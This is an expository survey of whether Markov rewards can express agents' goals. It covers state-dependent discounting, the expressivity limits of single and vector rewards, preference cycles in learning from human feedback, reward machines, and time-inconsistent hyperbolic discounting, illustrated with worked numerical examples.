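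A fixed discount factor can easily reproduce those three numbers. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 10, 0 and 5 per step would do it. But the agent also has preferences about when to jump:

| Starting path | What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Jumps down at once | 80 |
| Middle | Stays for one step, then jumps | 70 |
| High | Jumps twice in a row | 70 |
| High | Stays for one step, then jumps twice | 60 |

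With a fixed γ, the reward for one step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because the agent then faces a future worth 80. Likewise, the reward for one step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is higher by 10(1 − γ) at each step. For any γ below 1, the discounted differences add up to 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10 over an endless walk. The middle path is therefore worth 10 more than the high path, but the agent considers it worth 50 less.

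The agent's preferences don't look irrational, and they satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three concern planning:

- Two policies that produce exactly the same behaviour from a given state are equally good there.
- The agent ranks plans for the next step the same way before and after taking the present action.
- Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility ever closer to that of following the first policy forever.

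From these axioms Pitis derives a version of the Bellman equation in which the discount depends on the state and the action. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is

R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of the policy from the next state).

The argument resembles Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's. The agent's ranking of policies is the same before and after the action, so the two utilities can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. For the cliff, these numbers fit:

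| Action | Reward R | Discount Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

A step on the high path earns a large reward but halves the weight of all later rewards. If the agent keeps postponing the jump, the utility on the high path falls from 70 to 60, 55 and 52.5, approaching 50. On the middle path, it falls from 80 to 70 and 61.25, approaching 0.

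All these discounts are between 0 and 1, so the Markov Reward Theorem allows them. The cliff is therefore evidence against a fixed discount factor but not against Markov rewards.

Pitis also allows a "discount" above 1. Suppose the agent slips from the high path to the middle half the time, and staying on the high path has a Γ of 1.2. If the agent tries to stay on the high path and jumps to the low path after slipping, its utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. An agent that never slipped would accumulate unlimited utility, but the probability of never slipping is 0. Two economists, Meyer and Epstein, had ruled out such discounts by assuming that every sequence of steps, even an impossible one, has a bounded utility. Pitis replies that a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move repeatedly.

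### When a fixed discount factor is good enough

Although no fixed discount factor fits all of the agent's preferences, any γ below 1 can fit its best policy. Pitis proves that for each such γ, exactly one set of ordinary rewards gives every action its correct utility, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, the rewards are −3 for a step on the high path, −2 for a step on the middle path, and −2 for jumping from high to middle. An agent that maximises these rewards jumps down as soon as it can, which is the best policy under the original preferences.

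An agent with a worse policy can choose the wrong path. Suppose it has learned to stay on the middle path whenever it gets there. On the high path, staying forever appears to be worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, while jumping to the middle appears to be worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the agent jumps. According to the table of varying discounts, it has exchanged a utility of 50 for one of −2. Pitis considers this kind of reversal potentially serious because general-purpose agents, including people, may never find their best policy.

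### New states from equivalent histories

Both memorylessness and Pitis's axioms depend on the choice of state. When an agent's preferences depend on more of the past than the state records, Pitis shows how to build a new state that records enough:

1. Take all the histories that end in the same environmental state.
2. Group two of them together if the agent ranks every pair of future policies the same way after both.
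3. Treat each group as a new state.

The agent's ranking of policies now depends only on the new state, because two histories that led to different rankings would be in different groups. For the fruit eater, the procedure groups histories by the last fruit eaten and ignores everything earlier. For the musician, all performances with at least one mistake so far are in the same group at any given note, since they can no longer be perfect.

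How much grouping histories helps depends on the preferences. If every difference in the past matters to some future choice, each history stays in its own group, and the new state must contain the full history. Pitis notes that the number of groups can be uncountably infinite even when the environment has finitely many states.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops a similar construction for problems with a fixed end date. It also uses comparisons between different pasts, such as whether a person would rather face the same plan after a traumatic history or an elating one. Haskell merges two histories with the same physical state if the person is indifferent between them for every later plan, and remains so when any further steps are added to both. Under additional assumptions about continuity and consistency over time, the result is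 the smallest addition to the physical state that still lets the calculation proceed one step at a time.

Such constructions make memorylessness much easier to satisfy. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history, and the change in utility at each step is a Markov reward. The theorems are therefore informative only for a particular choice of state. If someone claims that a goal reduces to a reward at each step, it matters how much of the past the state has to contain.

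### Histories that the agent cannot rank

All these theorems assume complete preferences over lotteries. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, start instead with a person who compares definite histories and may leave some pairs unranked. This is closer to how developers collect people's judgements about an AI system's behaviour, although most methods for learning from those judgements assume they come from a hidden utility function.

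A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some histories unranked, as in Dubra and colleagues' theory. Drago and colleagues show that finding the smallest number of functions needed is NP-hard. They give an efficient method that may use more functions than necessary. It uses as many functions as there are histories in the largest set in which the person can't rank any pair.

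Even a complete ranking of histories may leave policies unranked, because it doesn't show how much better one history is than another. In one of their examples, two policies produce four histories with these probabilities:

| Policy | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the histories have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy is better by 0.2. If they have utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second is better by 0.4. Both sets of utilities fit the ranking, so Drago and colleagues count one policy as better only if it does better under every utility function that fits. They prove that, for a complete ranking, this is the same as requiring the better policy to have at least as high a chance of producing the best history, at least as high a chance of producing one of the best two, and so on down the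 list, with a higher chance at some point. The first policy passes for the best history and the best two, but fails for the best three because it has only an 80% chance of avoiding the worst history, against 90% for the second.

When the ranking leaves some pairs of histories unranked, the policy has to pass this test for every complete ranking consistent with it. With n histories there can be up to n! such rankings, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method exists.

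They also propose approximating preferences that no Markov reward fits exactly. Their method finds utilities that respect the ranking and rewards whose sums are as close as possible to those utilities, by minimizing the total squared error η. For a complete ranking, replacing the utilities with the rewards changes the performance of the best policy by at most 2√η.

This limit is useful only when the error is small. Suppose the fruit eater's mixed sequences have a utility of 1 and the uniform ones 0. If each fruit has a separate reward on each day, the sums closest to these utilities are 0.5 for all four sequences. Each is off by 0.5, so η = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the guaranteed limit is 2, although no policy could lose more than 1. A policy that maximizes these rewards can lose the full 1, because two apples earn the same total reward as an apple and an orange.

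### What the theorems require of people

By the Markov Reward Theorem, a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the axioms. A designer who uses a Markov reward to express a goal has therefore accepted preferences that satisfy them. But the proof gives no reason to think that people's preferences satisfy the axioms.

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people don't behave as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory prescribes. Bowling and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the goal a person has is different from how they behave in pursuing it. This is reasonable, since a person can want something and choose badly, but it doesn't show that people's goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues say their result presumes that goals can be rationally expressed.

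A 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue concluded that the discounted sum had little empirical support as a description of human behaviour. Pitis accepts this but asks how a rational agent should value the future, so doesn't regard the finding as a reason to give up discounting.

The difference matters when a program infers a person's reward function from their choices. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that the result may be inadequate unless the person's preferences satisfy the four axioms and additivity. For example, if the program's state leaves out yesterday's fruit and the fruit eater chooses apples and oranges equally often, the program might infer that the fruit eater doesn't care which they get.

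## Goals that a single reward function cannot express

The Markov Reward Theorem states which preferences a per-step reward can represent. Other researchers have asked whether any such reward can express the goals a designer might plausibly have. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants a learning agent, Bob, to do but can convey it only through rewards. Abel and Dabney later joined Bowling and Martin in replying to the counterexamples this research produced, so the dispute is less about the mathematics than about what should count as a goal.

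### Acceptable and unacceptable policies

In the simplest case, Alice sorts Bob's deterministic policies, which specify one action for each state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses her goal if all the acceptable policies, and only those, are optimal from the starting state. Abel and colleagues prove that sometimes no reward function can do this, and their examples show two different reasons why.

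Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen. Alice wants it to stay there, and to go straight back if it is ever in the hall. A second policy also keeps the robot in the kitchen, but would let it linger in the hall if it were ever there. Since the robot never leaves the kitchen under either policy, both earn the same rewards, and no reward function can make the policy Alice wants better than the other. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type of counterexample.

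They reply that a preference between policies has to come from a preference between the histories those policies produce. Alice's preference breaks this assumption, because the two policies produce the same history. They also object to defining goals by behaviour, since an agent that already has a list of what to do in every state has nothing left to work out. The reply is reasonable if Alice cares only about what happens. She might also care about what the robot would do if someone carried it into the hall, but then that event belongs in the model of the environment. If the model gives the event some chance of happening, the policies produce different histories, and a reward for going back can distinguish them.

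The entailment type of counterexample has the same structure as the fruit eater's two days. Let the state be the day, and suppose the acceptable policies are to eat an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then eating an apple and eating an orange are both best actions on each day. By the Bellman equation, any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal. Eating two apples or two oranges is therefore also optimal, although Alice wanted to exclude both.

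Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies need only be better than all the unacceptable ones. A reward function can meet this standard if two oranges is the only unacceptable plan. Alice can make an apple worth more than an orange on both days, which puts two apples first, the mixed plans in the middle and two oranges last. The original goal still can't be expressed, because the mixed plans can't both be worth more than both uniform ones.

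Bowling and colleagues reply that this goal violates their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Since γ(t) is never negative, Monday's fruit can weaken or cancel a preference about Tuesday's, but can't reverse it. They add that Abel and others later resolved the example by constructing a larger state. The same remedy would work for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which a robot on a grid may go in any of four directions but must never change direction. The state would have to include the robot's first direction.

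Such failures extend beyond a few contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But few designers would want a random set of policies, so these shares don't indicate how often the problem arises in practice.

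Alice can at least find out whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy collects them, with later visits discounted. Her requirements are therefore linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can find suitable rewards or show that none exist, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If Alice can use only a limited list of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard.

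Abel and colleagues tested designed rewards on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious and relied on slipping to make progress when next to the fire. With the designed rewards, a standard learning program soon found one of them. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Alice needs to know the environment in detail to design such rewards. Abel and colleagues also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

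### Several objectives

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. For any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward's ranking of imperfect policies matters too, as it did for the agent on Pitis's cliff.

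They apply this test to agents that have several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for speed, and a rule for combining the expected returns. They give four examples of such rules:

- Put the objectives in order of priority, and use a lower one only to break ties.
- Judge each policy by its lowest expected return on any objective.
- Count how many objectives reach a threshold.
- Maximise one objective, provided that another reaches a threshold.

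They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule only if the rule ranks policies by a weighted sum of the objectives. None of these four rules does this, except in special cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Suppose three policies have expected returns for safety and speed of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The second rule ranks the third policy highest, because its lowest return is 2 and the others' is 0. A weighted sum with weights v and w gives the three policies scores of 4v, 4w and 2v + 2w. The third score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

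The general proof represents each policy by a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, giving how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. For any reward function, the expected return is linear in this list. Suppose some reward function R ranks policies exactly as the rule does.

1. The rule considers only the expected returns on the k objectives. Two policies that match on all k are therefore equally good, so they must have the same expected return on R.
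2. If a policy gives every action some chance, small changes to those chances can move its list in any direction the environment permits. Because the returns are linear, what holds for these small changes holds for large ones too.
3. The return on R therefore never changes while the k returns stay fixed. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the k returns, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

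Skalse and Abate compare the result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if a group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them.

### A constraint that violates two axioms

The defenders' reply is that non-linear rules break the axioms of expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one expected return while keeping another above a limit, as in the last of the four rules. Three routes for an autonomous taxi are enough to illustrate the point. The taxi maximises its expected fares, provided that its expected safety score is at least 0:

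| Route | Fares | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | −1 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 |

The taxi ranks the ordinary route first, the cautious one second, and the fast one last because it breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi's route depends on a coin toss. It must take the cautious route on tails, but can choose the ordinary or fast route for heads. If it chooses the ordinary route, the expected fares are 0.5 and the expected safety score is 0.5. If it chooses the fast route, they are 1.5 and 0. Both plans meet the limit, so the taxi prefers the fast route on heads for its higher expected fares. This violates independence, which requires the taxi to still prefer the ordinary route.

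The same ranking violates continuity, which requires some lottery between the ordinary and fast routes to be exactly as good as the cautious route. No such lottery exists, because a lottery with any chance of the fast route has an expected safety score below 0 and is worse than the cautious route, while a lottery with no chance of the fast route is better.

Violating independence affects the taxi as it did the player with the switch. If the coin lands heads and the taxi considers only what can still happen, the fast route now breaks the limit, so the taxi abandons its plan and takes the ordinary route. To carry out the plan, it would have to be resolute in McClennen's sense.

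Such a constraint makes more sense for someone who cares about the average over many runs than for someone who gets only one. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two ways to combine objectives. One applies the utility function to the expected return on each objective, which suits a commuter who cares about average travel time over many months. The other applies the utility function to the returns of each run and then takes the expectation, which suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. A company with thousands of taxis might reasonably constrain its average safety score, but a passenger on a single trip gets no benefit from the safer route that the coin might have chosen.

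The two methods can disagree. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the return is (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the utility is the lower of the two numbers. Averaging the returns before applying the utility function gives (2, 2) and a utility of 2, while averaging last gives 0. The methods always agree if the utility function is linear. Averaging last satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because every history has a definite utility, but that utility still might not be expressible as a Markov reward.

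### Risk aversion

Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2 million. Expected utility theory represents this preference with a concave function of money, which rises less steeply as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, a designer cannot do the same with returns by finding a second reward whose return is a concave function of the original reward's return. This is because two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable infinite histories in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant.

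A single reward function can fail to express a goal because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. In an environment where only one path leads to each final state, the state already contains this information, so a suitable second reward can exist. But the designer would need to know the environment to construct that reward, and it wouldn't work in other environments.

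The result also depends on the fixed discount factor, which the Markov Reward Theorem doesn't require. Suppose an agent's rewards are never negative, and the utility of a history is 1 − 2^(−G), where G is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. This is a form of exponential utility, one of the standard ways to represent risk aversion. If a transition t with reward r comes before a history h, then

u(t·h) = (1 − 2^(−r)) + 2^(−r)u(h).

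The new reward is 1 − 2^(−r) and the discount is 2^(−r), so the formula has the form the theorem requires. Two steps with a reward of 1 each give a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals 1 − 2^(−2). Most other concave functions need a state that includes the running total.

Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that wants a high average total reward but dislikes variance. It receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose a policy's score is the mean of the total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, so the mean is 1.5, the variance is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. This best policy has to remember the first reward, so no Markov reward on the original states can make it the only optimal one. Bowling and colleagues attribute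 this to a violation of their fifth axiom and say that enlarging the state solves the problem.

A larger state recovers the best behaviour here, but not the preferences behind it. On the same scale, a certain 1 scores 1, a certain 0 scores 0, and a 10% chance of 1 (otherwise 0) scores 0.1 − 3 × 0.09 = −0.17. The agent therefore prefers 1 to 0, but prefers a certain 0 to a 10% chance of 1. This violates independence, and no amount of memory removes the violation. The scale also models caution poorly, because the agent turns down a chance to gain something even when it can't lose anything.

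### Abilities the agent should keep

The instruction "always be able to return to where you started" concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. The reward for a modal task depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that in any given environment, this reward can be replaced by an ordinary one, which doesn't depend on those probabilities. They also prove that no single ordinary reward can replace it in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition probabilities makes no real difference.

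In a familiar building, for example, a designer could list every room whose door locks from the outside and penalise the robot for entering those rooms, but a new building would need a new list. Reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know in advance, so Skalse and Abate don't consider this a satisfactory way to express the task.

Such instructions have practical uses. A simulation may underestimate how easily a robot can slip from one state into another, so training the robot to avoid states close to danger leaves more room for error than training it to avoid only the danger. Researchers trying to prevent side effects also often want AI systems to keep certain options open.

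Bowling and colleagues don't discuss modal tasks, but their framework suggests a reply because it allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. If the designer can observe whether there is still a way back, an ordinary reward can depend on that fact in any building. The theorem then holds, but the designer still has the difficult job of working out at every step whether a way back exists.

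### Pooled preferences that form a cycle

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, many people compare pairs of responses, and a program fits a reward model to their choices. The usual model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses. People prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with a probability of 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1 each time, so the three log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃,

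(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

No choice of rewards fits all three comparisons. The best compromise gives the responses equal rewards and predicts an even split every time.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

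Whether the cycle shows up depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish. If it can't distinguish the first response from the third, it must give them the same reward and predict an even split, although people choose the first only a third of the time. A more detailed model can distinguish all three, but no set of rewards can fit the whole cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of two parts, one from differences between responses that the model can't detect and one from comparisons that no single reward fits. Under mild assumptions, adding detail lowers their bound on the first part and raises their bound on the second. In tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the smallest total error.

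A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that the pooled preferences aren't anyone's goal. The hypothesis assumes that preferences are transitive, and the pooled ones aren't, but a reward can represent each of the three people's own preferences. This is a good defence of the hypothesis, but a company would still need a way to train one chatbot for all three people. It could give each person a separate reward, which removes the cycle, but then it would have to decide how to combine the rewards. That is harder if people discount the future at different rates.

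### Larger states and reward machines

Expanding the state, for example to record which fruit the fruit eater ate last, lets ordinary learning methods work, but the expanded state may have to contain the whole history.

Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine, which keeps the extra memory small when the goal has a simple structure. It is an automaton with a finite number of internal states. Certain events change the internal state, and the reward depends on the current one. The musician's goal needs only two internal states, "no mistakes so far" and "at least one mistake". If the ordinary state already records the position in the song, the machine only doubles the number of states, even for a song with a thousand notes. Because its memory is finite, a reward machine can't keep a running total that grows without limit.

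Neither remedy helps with the taxi's constraint, which violates the axioms for lotteries, or with pooled cycles, which violate the axioms for ranking itself. Remembering more of the past doesn't remove either violation.

### Vector rewards

A vector of separate rewards can express more goals than a single reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards separates that set from all other deterministic policies. For the fruit eater, the first reward could be 1 for each apple and the second −1 for each apple. If the expected total must be at least 1 for the first reward and at least −1 for the second, the only deterministic policies that qualify are those that eat exactly one apple.

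The result doesn't extend to policies that choose at random. Someone who tosses a coin each day to choose the fruit also eats one apple on average, which satisfies both constraints, but eats the same fruit on both days half the time. This happens because of taking the expectation first, as with the single taxi passenger.

With a vector of rewards, the designer still needs a utility function to choose a policy. Rodriguez-Soto points out that researchers often assume that every utility function has a best policy and that every preference has a utility function. Strict priorities are a counterexample to the second assumption. The first fails if, for example, a robot's policies can achieve any expected score from 0 to 1, and its utility equals the score below 1 but drops to 0 at exactly 1. For any policy that scores below 1, another scores slightly higher but still below 1, so no policy is best.

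Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions that guarantee that a best policy exists, both for averaging first and for averaging last. A further result gives conditions under which some utility function has the same best policies as a given preference relation. This function may rank the other policies differently than the relation does, so it meets a weaker standard than the one Skalse and Abate set for rewards.

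Computing a good policy is easiest when the utility function is smooth. Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the utility of the expected returns. They leave developing such methods to future work, although specialised algorithms already exist for many rules.

### What each goal language costs

Abel and Ho compare ways of expressing goals by their expressive power and by how easy they are to compute with. An important consideration is whether they allow dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation based on the Bellman equation. Their ratings include these:

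| Way of expressing a goal | Expressive power | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The baseline | Yes |
| Constraints | Greater | Yes |
| Risk-sensitive goals | Greater | Yes |
| Strict priorities | Greater | No |
| Temporal logic, including reward machines | Greater; covers order in time and regular patterns of events | Yes |
| Satisficing, or aiming for good enough | Greater | Unknown |

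Each rating covers a whole family of goals, so the table is only a rough guide. For example, exponential utility allows step-by-step calculation on the original states, but the variance penalty doesn't. Strict priorities may also give the lower objectives almost no influence, because exact ties on the first objective may be rare.

Abel and Ho also value goals that combine well. In their example, one route takes a rat to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another takes it to the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route to all three. This is a reason to express a goal as something other than a list of acceptable policies, even when the list describes the desired behaviour exactly.

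### Learning from preferences without a reward

A program can also learn from comparisons without first turning them into a reward, but this doesn't help if the method still has a single implicit reward. For example, direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but Dong and colleagues show that it faces the same tradeoff between detail and consistency.

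Other methods compare policies directly. In the cycle of three responses, a chatbot that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any one of them. No alternative beats it by majority, so it is a sensible compromise. If all three responses had equal rewards, a chatbot that always gave the first would count as just as good, although people prefer the third response over the first in two out of three comparisons. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) proves more generally that a problem can have optimal policies even when no reward function expresses the goal. However, methods that give up the reward lose the simplest way to divide credit among the steps of a long history.

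*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends only "a nuanced approach" to the reward hypothesis, but recommends entirely abandoning two other assumptions: the field's focus on environments rather than agents, and its view of learning as a search that ends with a solution. The paper acknowledges that "dogma" is an unfair name for the reward hypothesis, which is behind many of the field's successes. It recommends that designers keep the five axioms in mind and consider other ways to describe goals.

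Its main example concerns completeness. Someone may have no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast, but a single reward function requires one. A vector of rewards with no rule for combining them leaves such pairs unranked, much as Dubra and colleagues' sets of utility functions do. The agent then needs something like Petersen's rule to choose between policies that its goal doesn't rank.

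## Preferences that reverse as time passes

Most of the theorems about reward assume that an agent ranks two possible futures the same way today and tomorrow, but people often don't. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Such preferences are time-inconsistent, which means the agent will later want to abandon the plan it now ranks best, even though only the date has changed.

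### A reversal worked out

Suppose someone values a payment at its amount divided by 1 plus the delay in days. The two payments then have these values on different dates:

| Date of the choice | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 | $110 |
| Day 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | Equally good |
| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

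This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which gives a payment delayed by t a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount this way, but notes that researchers have debated the model's accuracy. The table uses k = 1, which makes the discounting very steep. With k below 0.1, the person would wait for the $110 even on day 30.

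An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal because it multiplies the value of the later payment by the same γ for the extra day, however far away that day is. If γ is above 10/11, the person prefers the $110 on every date, and if it is below, the $100. The hyperbolic weights multiply the value by 31/32 for the extra day when it is a month away, but by 1/2 when it is about to start.

The economist Robert Strotz proved the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). People who weight each future moment by its distance from the present will keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate. Suppose someone decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. They will keep to that plan in 1957 only if the relative weight of the two years is still the same. For this to hold at every date, each extra year of delay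 must multiply the weight by the same number.

The result doesn't cover weights attached to calendar dates. Strotz might look forward to champagne on September 26 because that day is his birthday. That reason doesn't get stronger as the day approaches, so it doesn't make his preferences reverse.

### Naive, committed and planning agents

Strotz describes three ways in which a time-inconsistent person might behave. A naive person doesn't notice the inconsistency and keeps making plans that they later abandon. Someone who does notice may commit themselves to a plan in advance, even if doing so has drawbacks. If they can't, they may choose the best plan among those they will carry out.

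Two more offers on day 0 show the difference. One is $3.30 in cash for giving up both later payments. The other is a 10-cent contract that forces the person to wait for the $110.

| Agent | On day 0 | Later | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses both offers | Takes $100 on day 30 | 3.23 |
| Commits | Pays for the contract | Gets $110 on day 31 | 3.34 |
| Plans ahead, with no contract available | Takes $3.30 | Gets nothing | 3.30 |

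The naive person expects to get the $110, worth 3.44 to them on day 0, so they neither accept the cash nor pay for a contract. The planner knows that they would take the $100, which is worth less to them on day 0 than the cash, so they accept the cash. By the preferences of day 0, the naive person does worst. By the preferences of day 30, the planner has made a terrible bargain, exchanging $100 for $3.30. Foresight helps the person by their day 0 preferences, but doesn't necessarily help them over the whole month.

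A naive person is also vulnerable to a money pump. If they own the right to the $100, they will pay a little on day 0 to exchange it for the right to the $110, and pay again on day 30 to switch back. McClennen's resolute agent would avoid this without a contract, by sticking to the plan it made on day 0. Gustafsson's objection still applies, since on day 30 the agent would be refusing the $100 it then prefers.

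According to Strotz, people often pay to commit themselves. He points to savings clubs with poor returns, and to his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thinks uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities makes people willing to pay to keep their options open, and that they would otherwise commit themselves even more often.

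### Which weights are consistent

The computer scientists Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write the equivalent of d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, some positive number α(k) satisfies

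d(k, t) = α(k) d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

If the condition holds, the agent at time k values every plan at α(k) times its value under the original weights, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. The condition is also necessary. If an agent can choose between two rewards at different times, and their sizes make it indifferent at the start, a consistent agent must still be indifferent at time k. The ratio of the weights on those two times must therefore be the same as before.

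An agent can therefore start with any weights and stay consistent, provided that it keeps their proportions. If the person in the example kept the hyperbolic weight that each date had on day 0, they would still compare 3.23 with 3.44 on day 30, and would wait. An agent that counts all rewards equally until a fixed date and ignores later ones is also consistent. If the weights may depend only on the delay, keeping their proportions requires a constant discount factor, as Strotz found.

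Becoming more patient with age can be consistent too. Suppose someone multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.5 for each year of waiting before age 30 and by 0.9 for each year after it. They are consistent if, at 20, they already use 0.9 for the wait from 40 to 41. If at 20 they use 0.5 for every future year, they will later abandon some of their plans. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small changes in the weights cause only small losses by the agent's original standard, so rounding errors have little effect.

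Hyperbolic weights can come from reasonable caution. Fedus and colleagues describe a 1998 result by Sozou about an agent that might not survive to collect its rewards. A known, constant risk has the same effect as an ordinary discount factor. If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, and its beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving until time t is 1/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbolic weight.

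This explains why someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow and also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. It doesn't justify switching to the $100 on day 30, because surviving for 30 days is evidence that the risk is low. With k = 1, their chance of surviving one more day is then 31/32, so the $110 is worth about $106.60 and they should wait. Updating on survival keeps the weights in their original proportions, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires.

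### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how much a naive agent can lose. At each step, the agent can either stop and collect a reward, or continue and get nothing for that step. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent counts rewards at the current step and the next one equally, and ignores everything later. It always prefers to stop at the next step rather than the current one, so it continues forever and never collects a reward. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the first four rewards would be worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58 at the start, so the agent would stop at the third step.

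An agent that knows how its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole outcome by the weights of its own step. Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating alone, even in situations the policy never reaches. If the game has a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards from it, as the planner did when taking the $3.30. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium also exists in endless games if there are finitely many actions and observations and the far future matters less and less.

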